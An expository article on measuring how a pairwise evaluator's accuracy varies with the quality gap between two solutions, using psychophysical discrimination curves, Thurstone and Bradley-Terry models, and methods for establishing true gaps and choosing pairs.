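# Measuring how evaluator accuracy changes with the quality gap between two solutions

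## Why one accuracy figure is not enough

In pairwise evaluation, an evaluator judges which of two solutions to the same problem is better. The evaluator may be a person, an AI model, or a person with an AI model's help. AI developers use these verdicts to rank models and the texts that models write. A common measure of an evaluator's performance is its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it picks the better solution.

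Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to perception, has an older and more detailed way of describing the same kind of skill. To measure how well someone can tell two weights apart, an experimenter varies the difference between the weights and records how often the person is right at each difference, which gives a curve of accuracy against weight difference. The same procedure works for routes, programs or proofs, provided someone can establish how much better one solution is than the other. That true difference, in a stated unit, is the quality gap.

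In an invented example, two planners each propose a route for a delivery van with thirty stops. Both routes visit every stop. One is 4% longer than the best known route and the other is 14% longer, so the quality gap is 10 percentage points. The 14% route is a valid-but-inferior solution, meaning that it meets every requirement but a better one is available. The evaluator sees both routes on a map without distances and must say which is better. The experimenter knows the answer from the distances.

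### The average depends on the test set

Suppose that a test contains pairs of only two sizes, some with a gap of 1 point and some with a gap of 13. An evaluator is right on 55% of the small-gap pairs, barely better than a coin toss, and on 95% of the large-gap pairs. Its average accuracy is

average accuracy = 0.55 × (1 − *w*) + 0.95 × *w*

where *w* is the share of pairs with the large gap. If four fifths of the pairs have large gaps, the evaluator scores 87%. If one fifth do, it scores 63%. The evaluator is the same in both cases, and only the test has changed.

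A second evaluator could be right 75% of the time at either gap. We'll call it the flat evaluator and the first one the steep evaluator.

| Share of pairs with the large gap | Steep evaluator | Flat evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 20% | 63% | 75% |

The tie on an even mix hides the fact that the two evaluators are not interchangeable. The flat evaluator is much better at separating near-equal routes, but it misjudges a quarter of the pairs that the steep evaluator almost always gets right. When the mix changes in either direction, one of them wins by 12 points.

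Brocai and Becker (2026) simulated this situation in *Pair Difficulty Matters*. Their artificial judges all agreed with simulated human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in where their disagreements fell. Some judges' disagreements were spread evenly across all pairs, while others' were mostly on pairs far apart in quality. Although the agreement figure was identical, the rankings produced from the judges' verdicts were not equally good.

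### What the curve contains

A discrimination curve plots the probability that the evaluator picks the better solution against the quality gap. The steep evaluator's accuracies of 55% and 95% are two points on such a curve. Measuring accuracy at more gap sizes would show the rest of its shape.

The curve starts at 50%, because when the gap is close to zero, an evaluator choosing between two solutions can only guess. Accuracy then rises with the gap. The gap at which it reaches 75% is the threshold, and an evaluator with a lower threshold can resolve finer differences. At large gaps the curve levels off, ideally at 100%, but it may level off lower because evaluators sometimes misread a question or press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. The error rate that remains at the largest gaps is the lapse rate. *Perception of saccadic reaction time*, a study of how people perceive the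 delay before an eye movement starts, fits this kind of curve, with chance at 50%, a threshold at 75% and an upper limit below 100% to allow for lapses.

This makes the flat evaluator look strange. It would have to detect very small differences in length to be right 75% of the time at a gap of 1 point, and still err a quarter of the time at a gap of 13 for some reason unrelated to length.

An evaluator may not reach a chosen accuracy threshold within the range of gaps that a test covers. In *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026), the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 ranked pairs of candidates by a property whose true values were known. As expected, its accuracy rose with the gap, from near chance when the two values were close to about 65% at the largest gaps. No 75% threshold can therefore be reported for that task.

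### Forced choice

Psychophysicists usually collect the data for such a curve by two-alternative forced choice. The observer sees two stimuli and must choose one, and may not answer "equal" or "I don't know". This rule is meant to keep the observer's willingness to commit out of the measurement, because two people with equally good eyesight may differ a great deal in how sure they want to be before they say that one light is brighter.

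The rule also recovers information that observers do not know they have. *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), the classic evidence for this, describes experiments that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow ran on each other. A modified post-office scale pressed on the subject's fingertip. The operator added a small weight and then removed it, or removed it and then added it, using a shuffled pack of cards to choose the order. The subject had to say which order it was and rate his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that it seemed nonsensical to answer at all.

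Peirce gave a confidence of 0 in 706 of his 1,125 trials but was still right in 62% of those 706. Jastrow, in a series with smaller weights, gave a confidence of 0 in 1,560 of 1,675 trials and was right in about two thirds of those 1,560. Jastrow's figure deserves some suspicion because both men admitted that in the later sessions he had begun unconsciously counting how many trials of each kind had passed and answering accordingly. This problem does not affect Peirce's own results.

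Peirce and Jastrow found that observers made more errors as the difference between two weights shrank, at about the rate the mathematical theory of errors predicted, but their accuracy stayed above one half. They found no smallest perceptible difference of the kind physiologists of the time assumed, below which an observer would be wrong as often as right. A threshold on a discrimination curve is therefore a point on a smooth slope, and an evaluator whose threshold is 5 points is still right more than half the time when the gap is 2 points.

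Requiring AI evaluators to pick a winner, with no ties allowed, also makes their accuracy easier to interpret. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had language models compare text passages by their relevance to a search query and let them declare a tie. When the models picked a winner, even the weakest was right more than 85% of the time, but they called more ties as the passages got closer in relevance grade. Excluding ties from the accuracy figure would therefore leave out many of the hard pairs, while counting them as errors would confuse caution with an inability to tell the passages apart. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) also recommends forced choice without ties, because a third answer makes the data harder to model.

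### The just-noticeable difference

The threshold is also called the just-noticeable difference, or JND. Peirce and Jastrow proposed measuring an observer's sensitivity by the difference at which he errs one time in four, and 75% correct is still the usual level. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) uses this level to compare human and simulated chart readers because it lies halfway between guessing and certainty.

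Nothing in perception singles out that percentage. *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement* calls 75% the conventional definition. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes*, a study of depth vision, uses 76% because it simplifies the arithmetic. Other definitions use the difference that people report noticing on half of the trials, which changes the task as well as the percentage. In the model described below, the steep evaluator's threshold is 5.4 points with a 75% criterion and about 10 points with a 90% criterion, so a threshold is hard to interpret without its percentage.

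The word "noticeable" can also mislead, because the evaluator has to notice a difference in quality, not just any difference. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk point out that a blurred copy of a photograph and a grainy copy look plainly different, yet viewers may find them equally far from a perfect picture. They therefore prefer the term "just-objectionable difference". Similarly, two routes for the van can be obviously different because they run in opposite directions around the city, yet be within a kilometre of each other in length.

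### Why accuracy rises with the gap

The standard explanation comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which starts from the fact that people contradict themselves. Someone who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions will sometimes change their verdict. Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. He called the size of the fluctuation the discriminal dispersion. His examples included children's drawings and school compositions as well as lifted weights and shades of grey, so the theory covered judgements of the quality of work from the beginning.

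For the two routes it works as follows. Write Δ for the quality gap, here 10 points. The evaluator forms an impression of each route, and each impression misses the truth by a random amount. The gap that the evaluator perceives is therefore Δ plus a random error. In the simplest version of the theory this error follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero. Its standard deviation, σ, is the comparison noise. The evaluator goes wrong only when the error favours the longer route by more than Δ, which gives

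P(correct) = Φ(Δ / σ)

where P(correct) is the probability of picking the better solution and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. At Δ = 0 the formula gives Φ(0), or 50%. As Δ grows, an error large enough to reverse the verdict becomes rare.

A comparison noise of 8 points reproduces the steep evaluator, which is right 55% of the time at a gap of 1 and 95% of the time at a gap of 13. It would be right 89% of the time on the pair of routes with a gap of 10. The gap at which an evaluator is right 75% of the time is always 0.674 × σ, where σ is the comparison noise, so halving the noise halves this threshold and makes the accuracy curve steeper.

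If the two impressions vary independently and by the same amount, σ is √2 (about 1.41) times the spread of a single impression. Thurstone's full law also covers impressions that have different spreads or are correlated. Spreads can differ because an ambiguous specimen leaves a less stable impression than a clear one. Impressions can be correlated because a judge in a generous mood, for instance, may overrate both specimens, and the two errors then partly cancel. Comparison noise therefore depends on both the evaluator and the kind of material. The same person may have a noise of 8 points on tidy maps and 15 on cluttered ones.

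The other model in common use carries the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. As *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had written it down in 1928, and they rediscovered it independently. Each solution *i* has a strength θᵢ, and the probability that the evaluator prefers *i* to *j* is

P(*i* over *j*) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

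where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Only the difference between the strengths counts. With a gap in percentage points, the formula becomes P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/*s*)), where *s* is a scale in points that does the work of σ, and the 75% threshold is about 1.1 × *s*. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) sets the two models side by side as members of one statistical family: a logistic curve takes the place of Φ, and the rest of the structure stays. The logistic curve also has a reading in Thurstone's terms. It results if the impressions follow an extreme-value distribution, which is lopsided, instead of a normal one.

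The table gives the accuracy that each model predicts for the routes. The Bradley-Terry column has the same threshold as the first Thurstone column.

| Quality gap (points) | Thurstone, noise of 8 | Thurstone, noise of 4 | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 55% |
| 5 | 73% | 89% | 73% |
| 10 | 89% | 99.4% | 88% |
| 13 | 95% | 99.9% | 93% |
| 20 | 99.4% | over 99.9% | 98.3% |

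Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk call the differences between the models minor and the choice between them a matter of preference. The table supports this for gaps of up to 10 points. At 20 points, the Bradley-Terry evaluator makes almost three times as many errors (1.7% against 0.6%), so the choice deserves more thought if rare errors on easy pairs matter.

A discrimination curve uses Thurstone's law differently from how he used it. Thurstone had no independent measure of how good a piece of handwriting was, so he worked backwards from the verdicts to a scale, which he defined so that impressions would spread normally along it. With the routes, the experimenter measures the gap before collecting the verdicts, so the data can contradict the formula. An evaluator might respond to how tangled a route looks and hardly at all to its length. The noise might also grow with the level of the pair. In the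 nineteenth century Ernst Weber found that the just-noticeable difference between lifted weights is roughly a constant fraction of the weight. If something similar held for wasted distance, a gap of 10 points would be easier to see between routes 4% and 14% too long than between routes 60% and 70% too long, and a single curve would not show the difference.

### Why this matters for supervising AI

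Part of supervising AI systems is finding broken solutions. For example, a route that misses a stop is broken, and anyone with the list of stops can discover this. Evaluators often find it harder to choose between two routes that both visit every stop. Stronger systems produce fewer broken solutions, so evaluators more often compare two that both work. If the quality gaps between those solutions are also small, the comparisons move towards the left end of the curve, where accuracy is lowest. The steep evaluator's accuracy could then fall from 87% on this year's outputs to 63% on next year's.

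That is a reason to measure accuracy by gap, not a finding, because how the evaluator's accuracy varies with the gap and how quickly the mix of pairs shifts will both differ from task to task. Brocai and Becker make a similar point when they write that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and tasks get harder, for example on leaderboards where the top models perform almost alike. But they also argue that, for now, the largest gains come from pairs far apart in quality, because AI judges still struggle with many tasks. They expect close pairs to be scarce in mathematics or programming, where a program can check the answers and the competing models differ clearly in skill.

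## Establishing the true quality gap

A discrimination curve requires a quality gap for every pair, established independently of the evaluator under test. An experimenter can compute or measure an objective for each solution, damage a good solution by a controlled amount, build a scale from many human judgements, or rely on the general strength of the models that wrote the answers. A computed or measured objective is best where one exists. Using model strength takes the least effort but is the least reliable method.

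### A computed or measured objective

Many planning problems come with a number to minimise or maximise, such as distance, cost or profit. Operations researchers express the quality of a solution *x* as its optimality gap:

gap(*x*) = (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*\*)) / |*f*(*x*\*)|

Here *f*(*x*) is the solution's objective value and *f*(*x*\*) is the value of the best possible solution, *x*\*. The sign flips for problems where higher is better. If the shortest possible route for the van is 100 km, a 114 km route has an optimality gap of 14%. The quality gap between two solutions, *x* and *y*, is the absolute difference between their optimality gaps, which simplifies to |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| / |*f*(*x*\*)|.

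In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) used this formula to grade six AI models on 200 planning problems from ten fields. The optimisation program Gurobi had found a solution to each problem and proved that no better one existed. The models had to answer without such a program. Tso and colleagues recomputed each solution's objective value from its decisions instead of using the value the model reported, which was wrong on 20 to 34 of the 200 problems, depending on the model.

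On larger problems, even a good solver may not find the optimum. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of 180 problems from the operations research literature, gave Gurobi an hour for each large instance. In 471 of 900 cases, Gurobi returned a valid solution that it could not prove optimal. The solver gap is the distance between that solution's value and the solver's bound on the best possible value, and its median in these cases was 24.3%.

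Measuring two solutions against a reference that hasn't been proven optimal can distort the size of the gap between them, but not their order, because both are measured against the same reference. Suppose the best known route is 100 km and the solver has only ruled out routes shorter than 76 km. Routes of 104 and 114 km are 10 percentage points apart relative to the best known route, but could be as much as 13 points apart relative to the true optimum.

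Other fields use a simulator or a laboratory instead of a solver. For example, *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* used experimental labels as its reference for molecules.

An objective covers only what someone wrote into it. If the objective is route length but drivers also want to avoid a dangerous junction, the shorter route may not be the better one. The evaluator therefore needs to know the objective, because otherwise its "errors" may be sound judgements by a different standard.

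### Checking validity first

A route that skips three stops may well be shorter than the best complete route, in which case the formula would give it a negative optimality gap and rank it first. To get pairs of valid solutions in which one is worse, the experimenter has to check validity first and compute gaps only for the solutions that pass. Tso and colleagues worked in this order, using software that checked each constraint separately and marked a solution invalid if it violated any of them.

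A good objective value does not replace this check. Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, describe an AI model that translated an aircraft assignment problem into equations for a solver. The optimality gap was zero, even though the model had captured only two of the four true constraints and left out the capacity limits. The missing constraints evidently did not change the optimal value for that set of numbers, but with other numbers the same equations could produce an impossible plan.

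Models produce valid but inferior solutions in ordinary attempts at a problem, so researchers don't have to construct them. In the facility location problems in *ConstraintBench*, the model decides which depots to open and which customers each depot serves, at the lowest total cost. Six models made 120 attempts and produced 102 valid solutions, with a median optimality gap of 9.41%. Even the best solution was 0.80% from the optimum. Tso and colleagues suggest that the models followed reasonable rules of thumb, such as opening cheap depots and assigning nearby customers to them, which give good plans but not the best one.

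| Problem type | Valid solutions (of 120) | Within 1% of optimum | Within 5% of optimum | Median optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 102 | 2% | 27% | 9.41% |
| Vehicle routing | 50 | 6% | 40% | 9.85% |
| Order fulfilment | 95 | 46% | 68% | 1.16% |
| Production mix | 100 | 87% | 96% | 0.03% |

Quality gaps depend heavily on the type of problem. Pairs of production plans would mostly be near-ties, while facility location and vehicle routing give a wider spread. The models date from early 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones may leave smaller gaps.

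These figures measure each solution's distance from the optimum, not the quality gap between two solutions. Two plans that each cost 9% too much have a gap of zero between them. But the 102 facility location solutions answer only 20 problems, so they contain at least 210 pairs of solutions to the same problem, and each pair's gap can be calculated from the two costs.

### Choosing the unit

The same two routes can be 10 km, 10 points or 9.6% apart, depending on how the gap is measured. The table compares a pair of good routes with a pair of poor ones, for a problem whose shortest route is 100 km.

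| Unit | 104 km against 114 km | 160 km against 170 km |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 10 km | 10 km |
| Difference as a share of the optimum | 10 points | 10 points |
| Ratio | 1.096 | 1.063 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 0.092 | 0.061 |
| Difference divided by a standard deviation of 20 km | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A raw difference works well within one problem but badly across several, since 10 km matters much more on a city route than on a tour of the country. Dividing the difference by the optimum fixes this, as does taking the ratio of the two solutions' values, which doesn't require knowing the optimum. Taking the logarithm of the ratio makes gaps additive, so the gap from A to C equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Neither ratios nor logarithms work for objectives that can be zero or negative, such as profit.

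Dividing the gap by the dataset's standard deviation puts quantities with different units, such as a molecule's solubility and its melting point, on one scale, but it also makes the gap depend on which other solutions are in the dataset. If someone adds enough very bad routes to double the standard deviation, every existing gap halves, even though the routes in those pairs haven't changed. A threshold in standard deviations is therefore only useful to readers who also know the standard deviation in the original unit.

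The unit also matters because it may affect how well the measured gap matches what the evaluator perceives. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference people can notice between two lifted weights is a constant fraction of the weight. If the law also held for production plans, a €10,000 difference in profit would be easier to see between plans that earn €10,000 and €20,000 than between plans that earn €90,000 and €100,000. The same raw gap would therefore be easier to see between two poor plans than between two good ones. For costs and distances, it would be easier to see between two good solutions, because good solutions have the smaller numbers.

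To test whether the raw difference in quality is a good unit for the gap, the experimenter can sort the pairs into bands by the average quality of their two solutions and plot an accuracy curve for each band. If the curves coincide when plotted against the raw difference, it is a good unit. If they coincide only when plotted against the difference in log quality, the evaluator follows Weber's law. If they coincide in neither plot, no single curve describes the evaluator, and any threshold must be reported with the quality level it applies to.

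Evaluator accuracy can also differ between bands for reasons other than the size of the gap. For instance, very poor routes often cross themselves, which gives the evaluator a visible clue that pairs of good routes lack.

### Damaging a good solution

When no objective exists, an experimenter can take a good solution and make it worse. It is then nearly certain which of the two is better, but the size of the gap is harder to establish.

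*LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) degraded drone photographs in steps and computed the rank correlation between the severity of the damage and the drop in an AI judge's score. Rank correlation is suitable here because severity levels have an order but not necessarily equal steps. A curve over such levels can show that evaluator accuracy rises with damage, but a threshold of "level 3" has no meaning outside that degradation procedure.

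Severity levels do not transfer well between kinds of fault either. *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (2026) graded faults from subtle to heavy in both the documentation and the code of Java programs. All seven AI models it tested penalised documentation faults more than code faults, and separated the severities of documentation faults more clearly.

Edit size is no better as a measure of the quality gap. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) made small changes to the meaning of texts and recorded how often seven AI judges responded. Removing a condition changed the text's length by a median of 13.0%, compared with 3.2% for strengthening a quantifier. But the judges responded to only 38% of the removed conditions and to 45% of the strengthened quantifiers. The study could not vary size and type separately, because each type of edit had its own typical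 size.

Heavy damage creates another problem, because an evaluator that rejects a broken text has shown that it can detect damage, not that it can choose between two texts that both work. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) corrupted film reviews by increasing amounts, and the corrupted and masked words soon wiped out the content.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected flaws more carefully in *RankJudge*. They pointed out that a judge can find an error added to one of two otherwise identical texts without assessing the quality of either. They therefore had an AI model write two separate conversations about the same document and put a single flaw into one turn of one of them. In the better conversation, the assistant faces the same kind of difficulty and handles it well. For example, if the flaw is an invented answer to a question the document doesn't cover, the user in the better conversation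 also asks such a question, and the assistant admits it cannot answer. The flawed turn also had to match the others in tone and length.

Of 1,200 candidate pairs, 821 passed three rounds of automatic checks. Tang and colleagues then read 120 of these and found 17 that were ambiguous or did not match their labels. Some of the 17 merely fitted two categories of flaw, so not all of them had the wrong winner.

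*RankJudge* identifies the better item in each pair but doesn't measure how much better it is. There is no unit for comparing the severity of different flaws, such as a self-contradiction and an evasive answer.

They also differ from natural pairs, where the two solutions usually differ in many places and each is better in some ways. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool that tests AI judges with deliberate changes, warns that its catalogue covers only part of real variation and that changes written by an AI model may introduce errors of their own.

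For problems with an objective, an experimenter can check whether injected flaws are a fair substitute. With the van, the experimenter would swap stops in good routes, compute the new lengths, and compare the evaluator's accuracy on these routes with its accuracy on routes from real planners at the same gaps. The damaged routes may well be easier to judge, because random swaps tend to leave crossing lines, while a planner's mediocre route can look tidy. Without this check, a curve from injected flaws shows only how well the evaluator detects those flaws.

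### A scale built from human judgements

No formula measures the quality of essays, summaries or advice, so people's judgements may be the only reference available. The experimenter collects many verdicts or ratings and fits a model, such as Thurstone or Bradley-Terry, that places each solution on a scale. The quality gap is the distance between two solutions on that scale.

Thurstone's scale takes its unit from the raters' disagreement. When the unit is the standard deviation of the comparison noise, a gap of 1 means that 84% of verdicts favour the better solution. If the same raters became more consistent, the measured gap between the same two essays would grow. A single evaluator exactly as noisy as the raters would reach the 75% accuracy threshold at a gap of 0.674, whatever the material. A threshold on this scale therefore describes the evaluator relative to the raters, whereas a threshold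 in kilometres doesn't depend on them.

The choice of raters also matters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted one quality scale to human ratings of 1,600 summaries and another to AI ratings of the same summaries. Each scale separated the summaries reliably, but the two correlated at only 0.37. Random error alone is unlikely to explain such a low correlation between reliable scales, so the human and AI raters were probably responding partly to different things.

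Raters can agree on which solution is better but disagree on how much better it is. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) asked a human and an AI judge to rate the raw and AI-cleaned versions of 20 pieces of code. Each rater preferred the cleaned-up version in at least 18 cases, but the AI judge's average gap between versions was 2.8 times as large as the human's. The experiment had only one human rater and no outside reference, so it doesn't establish which rater was closer to the truth.

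### Keeping the evaluator out of the reference

Testing an evaluator against a quality scale is circular if the evaluator's own judgements helped to build the scale. Suppose ten raters compare pairs of equally good essays and all of them guess. Chance will usually produce a majority for one essay, and on average 62% of the votes will agree with it (counting an even split as 50%). Anyone who takes the majority as the truth will conclude that these raters have some skill. A new rater who also guesses would agree with the majority only half the time, because the new rater's votes didn't help to form it.

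The difficulty ratings in *RankJudge* are circular in this way. Tang and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model in which judges compete against pairs:

P(correct) = *a* / (*a* + *d*)

where *a* is the judge's ability and *d* is the pair's difficulty. A pair gets a high difficulty because many of the judges failed on it, so their accuracy is bound to fall as difficulty rises. This does no harm if the purpose is to rank the judges, but a plot of accuracy against *d* is not a discrimination curve.

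The same caution applies to *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), where AI graders' accuracy fell steadily across five groups of student answers. The study formed these groups using difficulty estimates it had fitted to grading results.

An AI model can also influence the reference by writing the test. In *RankJudge*, GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations and ranked second among 21 judges. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed.

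Keeping the judgements that establish the true quality gap separate from those being tested avoids this problem. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied how well people's ratings of harmful AI output follow the severity of the harm, which cannot be observed directly. They used two references, one from separately trained raters who followed written guidelines and one from the crowd of ordinary raters, excluding whoever was being evaluated.

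When there are no separate raters, the experimenter can split the existing ones at random, build the scale from one half, test the other half against it, and then swap. The split also shows how stable the scale is. In the study of student answers, estimates from two random halves of the data correlated at about 0.99 for the ability of the graders but only about 0.79 for the difficulty of the answers. The gap between two solutions depends on their individual positions on the scale, so the data can give highly consistent estimates of evaluators' ability and still be too rough to measure the gap between a particular pair.

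Splitting the raters into two halves does not remove a bias that both halves share. If both prefer long essays, longer essays will score higher on the scale, and evaluators with the same preference will look accurate. Mishra and colleagues therefore advise interpreting their results in light of the reference chosen.

### The strength of the models that wrote the answers

The easiest alternative to measuring the gap is to assume that the stronger model's answer is better, and that the gap is larger when the models are further apart. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used this rule to label training data. On pairs of answers from models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, the rule matched GPT-4o's preferences 80.5% of the time.

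Agreement with correct answers can be much lower. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) tested the rule on seven pairs of models, using questions with known answers. Only 17.6% to 23.6% of the response pairs had one right and one wrong answer, and in most of the rest both were wrong. In the pairs with one right answer, the larger model was right in 84.5% to 89.1% of cases on search tasks, but in only 66.3% to 66.8% on reasoning tasks. If model size were the reference on those reasoning tasks, an evaluator that never made a mistake would appear about 67% accurate.

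Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, distinguish the gap between two models from the gap between two of their answers. They paired one weak model with progressively stronger ones and had an AI judge rate the reasoning in each answer from 1 to 5. The stronger model's average lead in how well the steps followed from each other grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points, so model strength does predict the average gap. But they point out that two pairs of answers from the same two models "can differ enormously". If accuracy is plotted against the gap between models, each point therefore mixes near-ties, large gaps and pairs in which the weaker model did better. The evaluator may also favour a stronger model's style, and using model strength as the measure of quality would count that preference as evaluator skill.

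### Error in the measured gap

Even a good reference contains some error. Suppose that a simulator estimates the cost of each delivery route with a standard error of 5 points, so that repeated estimates of one route would scatter around its true cost with a standard deviation of 5. The measured gap *d* is the true gap Δ plus the difference between two such errors. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the measured gap is

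*s* = √(5² + 5²) = √50 ≈ 7.07

Now suppose that the measured gap is 5 points. With a flat prior, meaning that the experimenter considered all gaps equally likely before measuring, the true gap follows a normal distribution centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 7.07. The measured order is wrong if the true gap is below zero:

P(wrong order) = Φ((0 − 5) / 7.07) = Φ(−0.71) ≈ 24%

A perfect evaluator always picks the truly better route, so it contradicts the reference in those 24% of cases and appears to be 76% accurate. An experimenter who overlooked this would attribute the simulator's error to the evaluator.

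The flat prior makes measured gaps look slightly more reliable than they are, because near-ties are usually more common than large gaps. If the true gaps (with a sign for which route is better) are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10, a measured gap of 5 corresponds to an expected true gap of 3.3, and the chance of a wrong order rises to 28%.

The most direct remedy is to measure more often. Four independent measurements of each route halve the standard error, and sixteen divide it by four. With a flat prior, a perfect evaluator would then appear this accurate:

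| Measured gap (points) | 1 measurement per route | 4 measurements | 16 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 71% | 87% |
| 5 | 76% | 92% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 92% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Measuring both solutions under the same conditions also reduces the error in the gap. If the simulator runs both routes through the same days of traffic, a day of heavy traffic raises both costs, and part of the error cancels when the experimenter subtracts one from the other. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, *s* falls from 7.07 to 5, and the chance of a wrong order at a measured gap of 5 falls from 24% to 16%.

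Where more measurement is too expensive, the experimenter can include the error in the model of the curve. An imperfect evaluator adds its own comparison noise, σ, to the error of the reference. If the two are independent and the prior is flat, the accuracy that the experimenter observes is

P(evaluator agrees with the measured order) = Φ(*d* / √(σ² + *s*²))

The reference error therefore looks exactly like extra comparison noise. The steep evaluator, whose noise is 8 points, would appear to have a noise of √(64 + 50), or 10.7 points, and a 75% threshold of 7.2 points instead of 5.4. An experimenter who knows *s* from repeated measurements can subtract *s*² from the squared apparent noise and recover the evaluator's own σ.

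Repetition and this correction don't help with an error that is the same every time. For example, a simulator that doesn't account for a bridge closure will underestimate the travel time of every route across that bridge, however often it runs.

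## Choosing pairs and collecting verdicts

Once every solution's quality has been measured, the experimenter chooses which solutions to pair. Both solutions in a pair have to answer the same problem. If one route visits thirty suburban stops and the other visits twelve downtown stops, an evaluator comparing them has to account for the difference between the problems as well as the difference in solution quality.

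### Spreading the pairs over the range of gaps

The easiest way to form pairs is to draw two solutions to a problem at random, but this usually gives too many small gaps and too few large ones. Suppose the optimality gaps of the available routes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two random routes then has a standard deviation of √2 × 5, or 7.1 points. About 22% of random pairs differ by less than 2 points, where the steep evaluator is close to guessing. Only 0.5% differ by more than 20 points, which is about one pair in a test of 200. The imbalance is worse for some problems, such as the production-mix problems Tso and colleagues used, where most random pairs would be near-ties.

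A better method is to list every pair within each problem, sort the pairs into bands by gap, and draw about the same number from each band. Each band should include many problems. Otherwise the large gaps may all come from a few confusing maps, and accuracy at large gaps will partly reflect those maps. Limiting how often any one solution appears also helps, because a single terrible route can produce most of the large gaps.

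The set also needs some pairs with no quality gap. The same route shown twice has no right answer, but an evaluator with no order bias will choose the first and second copies equally often. If it picks the first copy 69% of the time, it favours whatever comes first. Two different routes of equal length can reveal other biases, such as a consistent preference for the tidier-looking route.

Pairs with very large gaps show how often an evaluator lapses. At a gap of 30 points, comparison noise alone would cause the steep evaluator to err on less than one in 10,000 pairs, so almost any error there is a lapse. If real planners rarely produce routes that far apart, the experimenter can create such pairs by damaging good routes, provided the damaged routes still visit every stop. Lapses are rare, so measuring their rate takes many pairs. If an evaluator makes no errors on 60 easy pairs, the upper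 limit on its lapse rate (at 95% confidence) is still nearly 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 pairs without an error.

### Where a verdict is most informative

It is hard to estimate an evaluator's noise from near-ties, because precise and imprecise evaluators are both close to guessing on them. Halving the steep evaluator's noise would raise its accuracy by only 5 percentage points at a gap of 1 point, but by 16 at a gap of 5. At a gap of 30, halving the noise would make almost no difference, because the evaluator would already be right almost every time.

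Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity, makes this precise. For the curve P(correct) = Φ(Δ/σ), one verdict carries this much information about the noise σ:

*I* = *z*² φ(*z*)² / (σ² Φ(*z*) (1 − Φ(*z*))), with *z* = Δ/σ

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. For the steep evaluator, a verdict at its 75% threshold of 5.4 points carries about 25 times as much information as one at 1 point. The peak is higher up, at about 12.6 points, where accuracy is 94% and each verdict is worth 2.5 times as much as at the threshold. But that calculation assumes no lapses. With a lapse rate of 2%, errors on easy pairs become harder to interpret and the best gap falls to about 11 points. Most pairs should therefore have gaps between the threshold and roughly twice the threshold, with some elsewhere to check the shape of the curve.

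The best placement of stimuli depends on what the experimenter wants to estimate. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ALINE*, trained a neural network to choose each stimulus in an experiment and update its estimates after each response. One test used a curve with four parameters: threshold, slope, guess rate and lapse rate. When set to estimate the threshold and slope, the network chose stimuli near the estimated threshold. When set to estimate the guess and lapse rates, it chose very easy stimuli at the extremes, where a mistake is more likely to come from random behaviour than from limited sensitivity.

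In the same test, QUEST+, an established method that estimates all four parameters at once, estimated the guess and lapse rates poorly because it chose stimuli mainly to estimate the threshold and slope, which are easier to estimate. In a forced choice between two solutions, the guess rate is known to be 50%, so an experimenter who cares about lapses should reserve a fixed share of the pairs for very large gaps.

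### Fixed levels and adaptive procedures

The experimenter can choose all the gaps in advance and present the pairs in random order, which psychophysicists call the method of constant stimuli. An adaptive procedure instead chooses each gap based on the answers so far.

The simplest adaptive procedure is a staircase, which might shrink the gap by 1 point after a correct verdict and widen it by 3 points after a wrong one. These steps balance on average when *p* × 1 = (1 − *p*) × 3, where *p* is the evaluator's accuracy. This gives *p* = 0.75, so the gap hovers around the 75% threshold.

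QUEST+ starts with a range of possible curves and a probability for each. After every answer, it updates the probabilities and picks the next stimulus to minimize the expected remaining uncertainty. Watson's *QUEST+* presents it as a general method that can estimate slopes and lapse rates as well as thresholds, and can build a Thurstone scale from pair comparisons.

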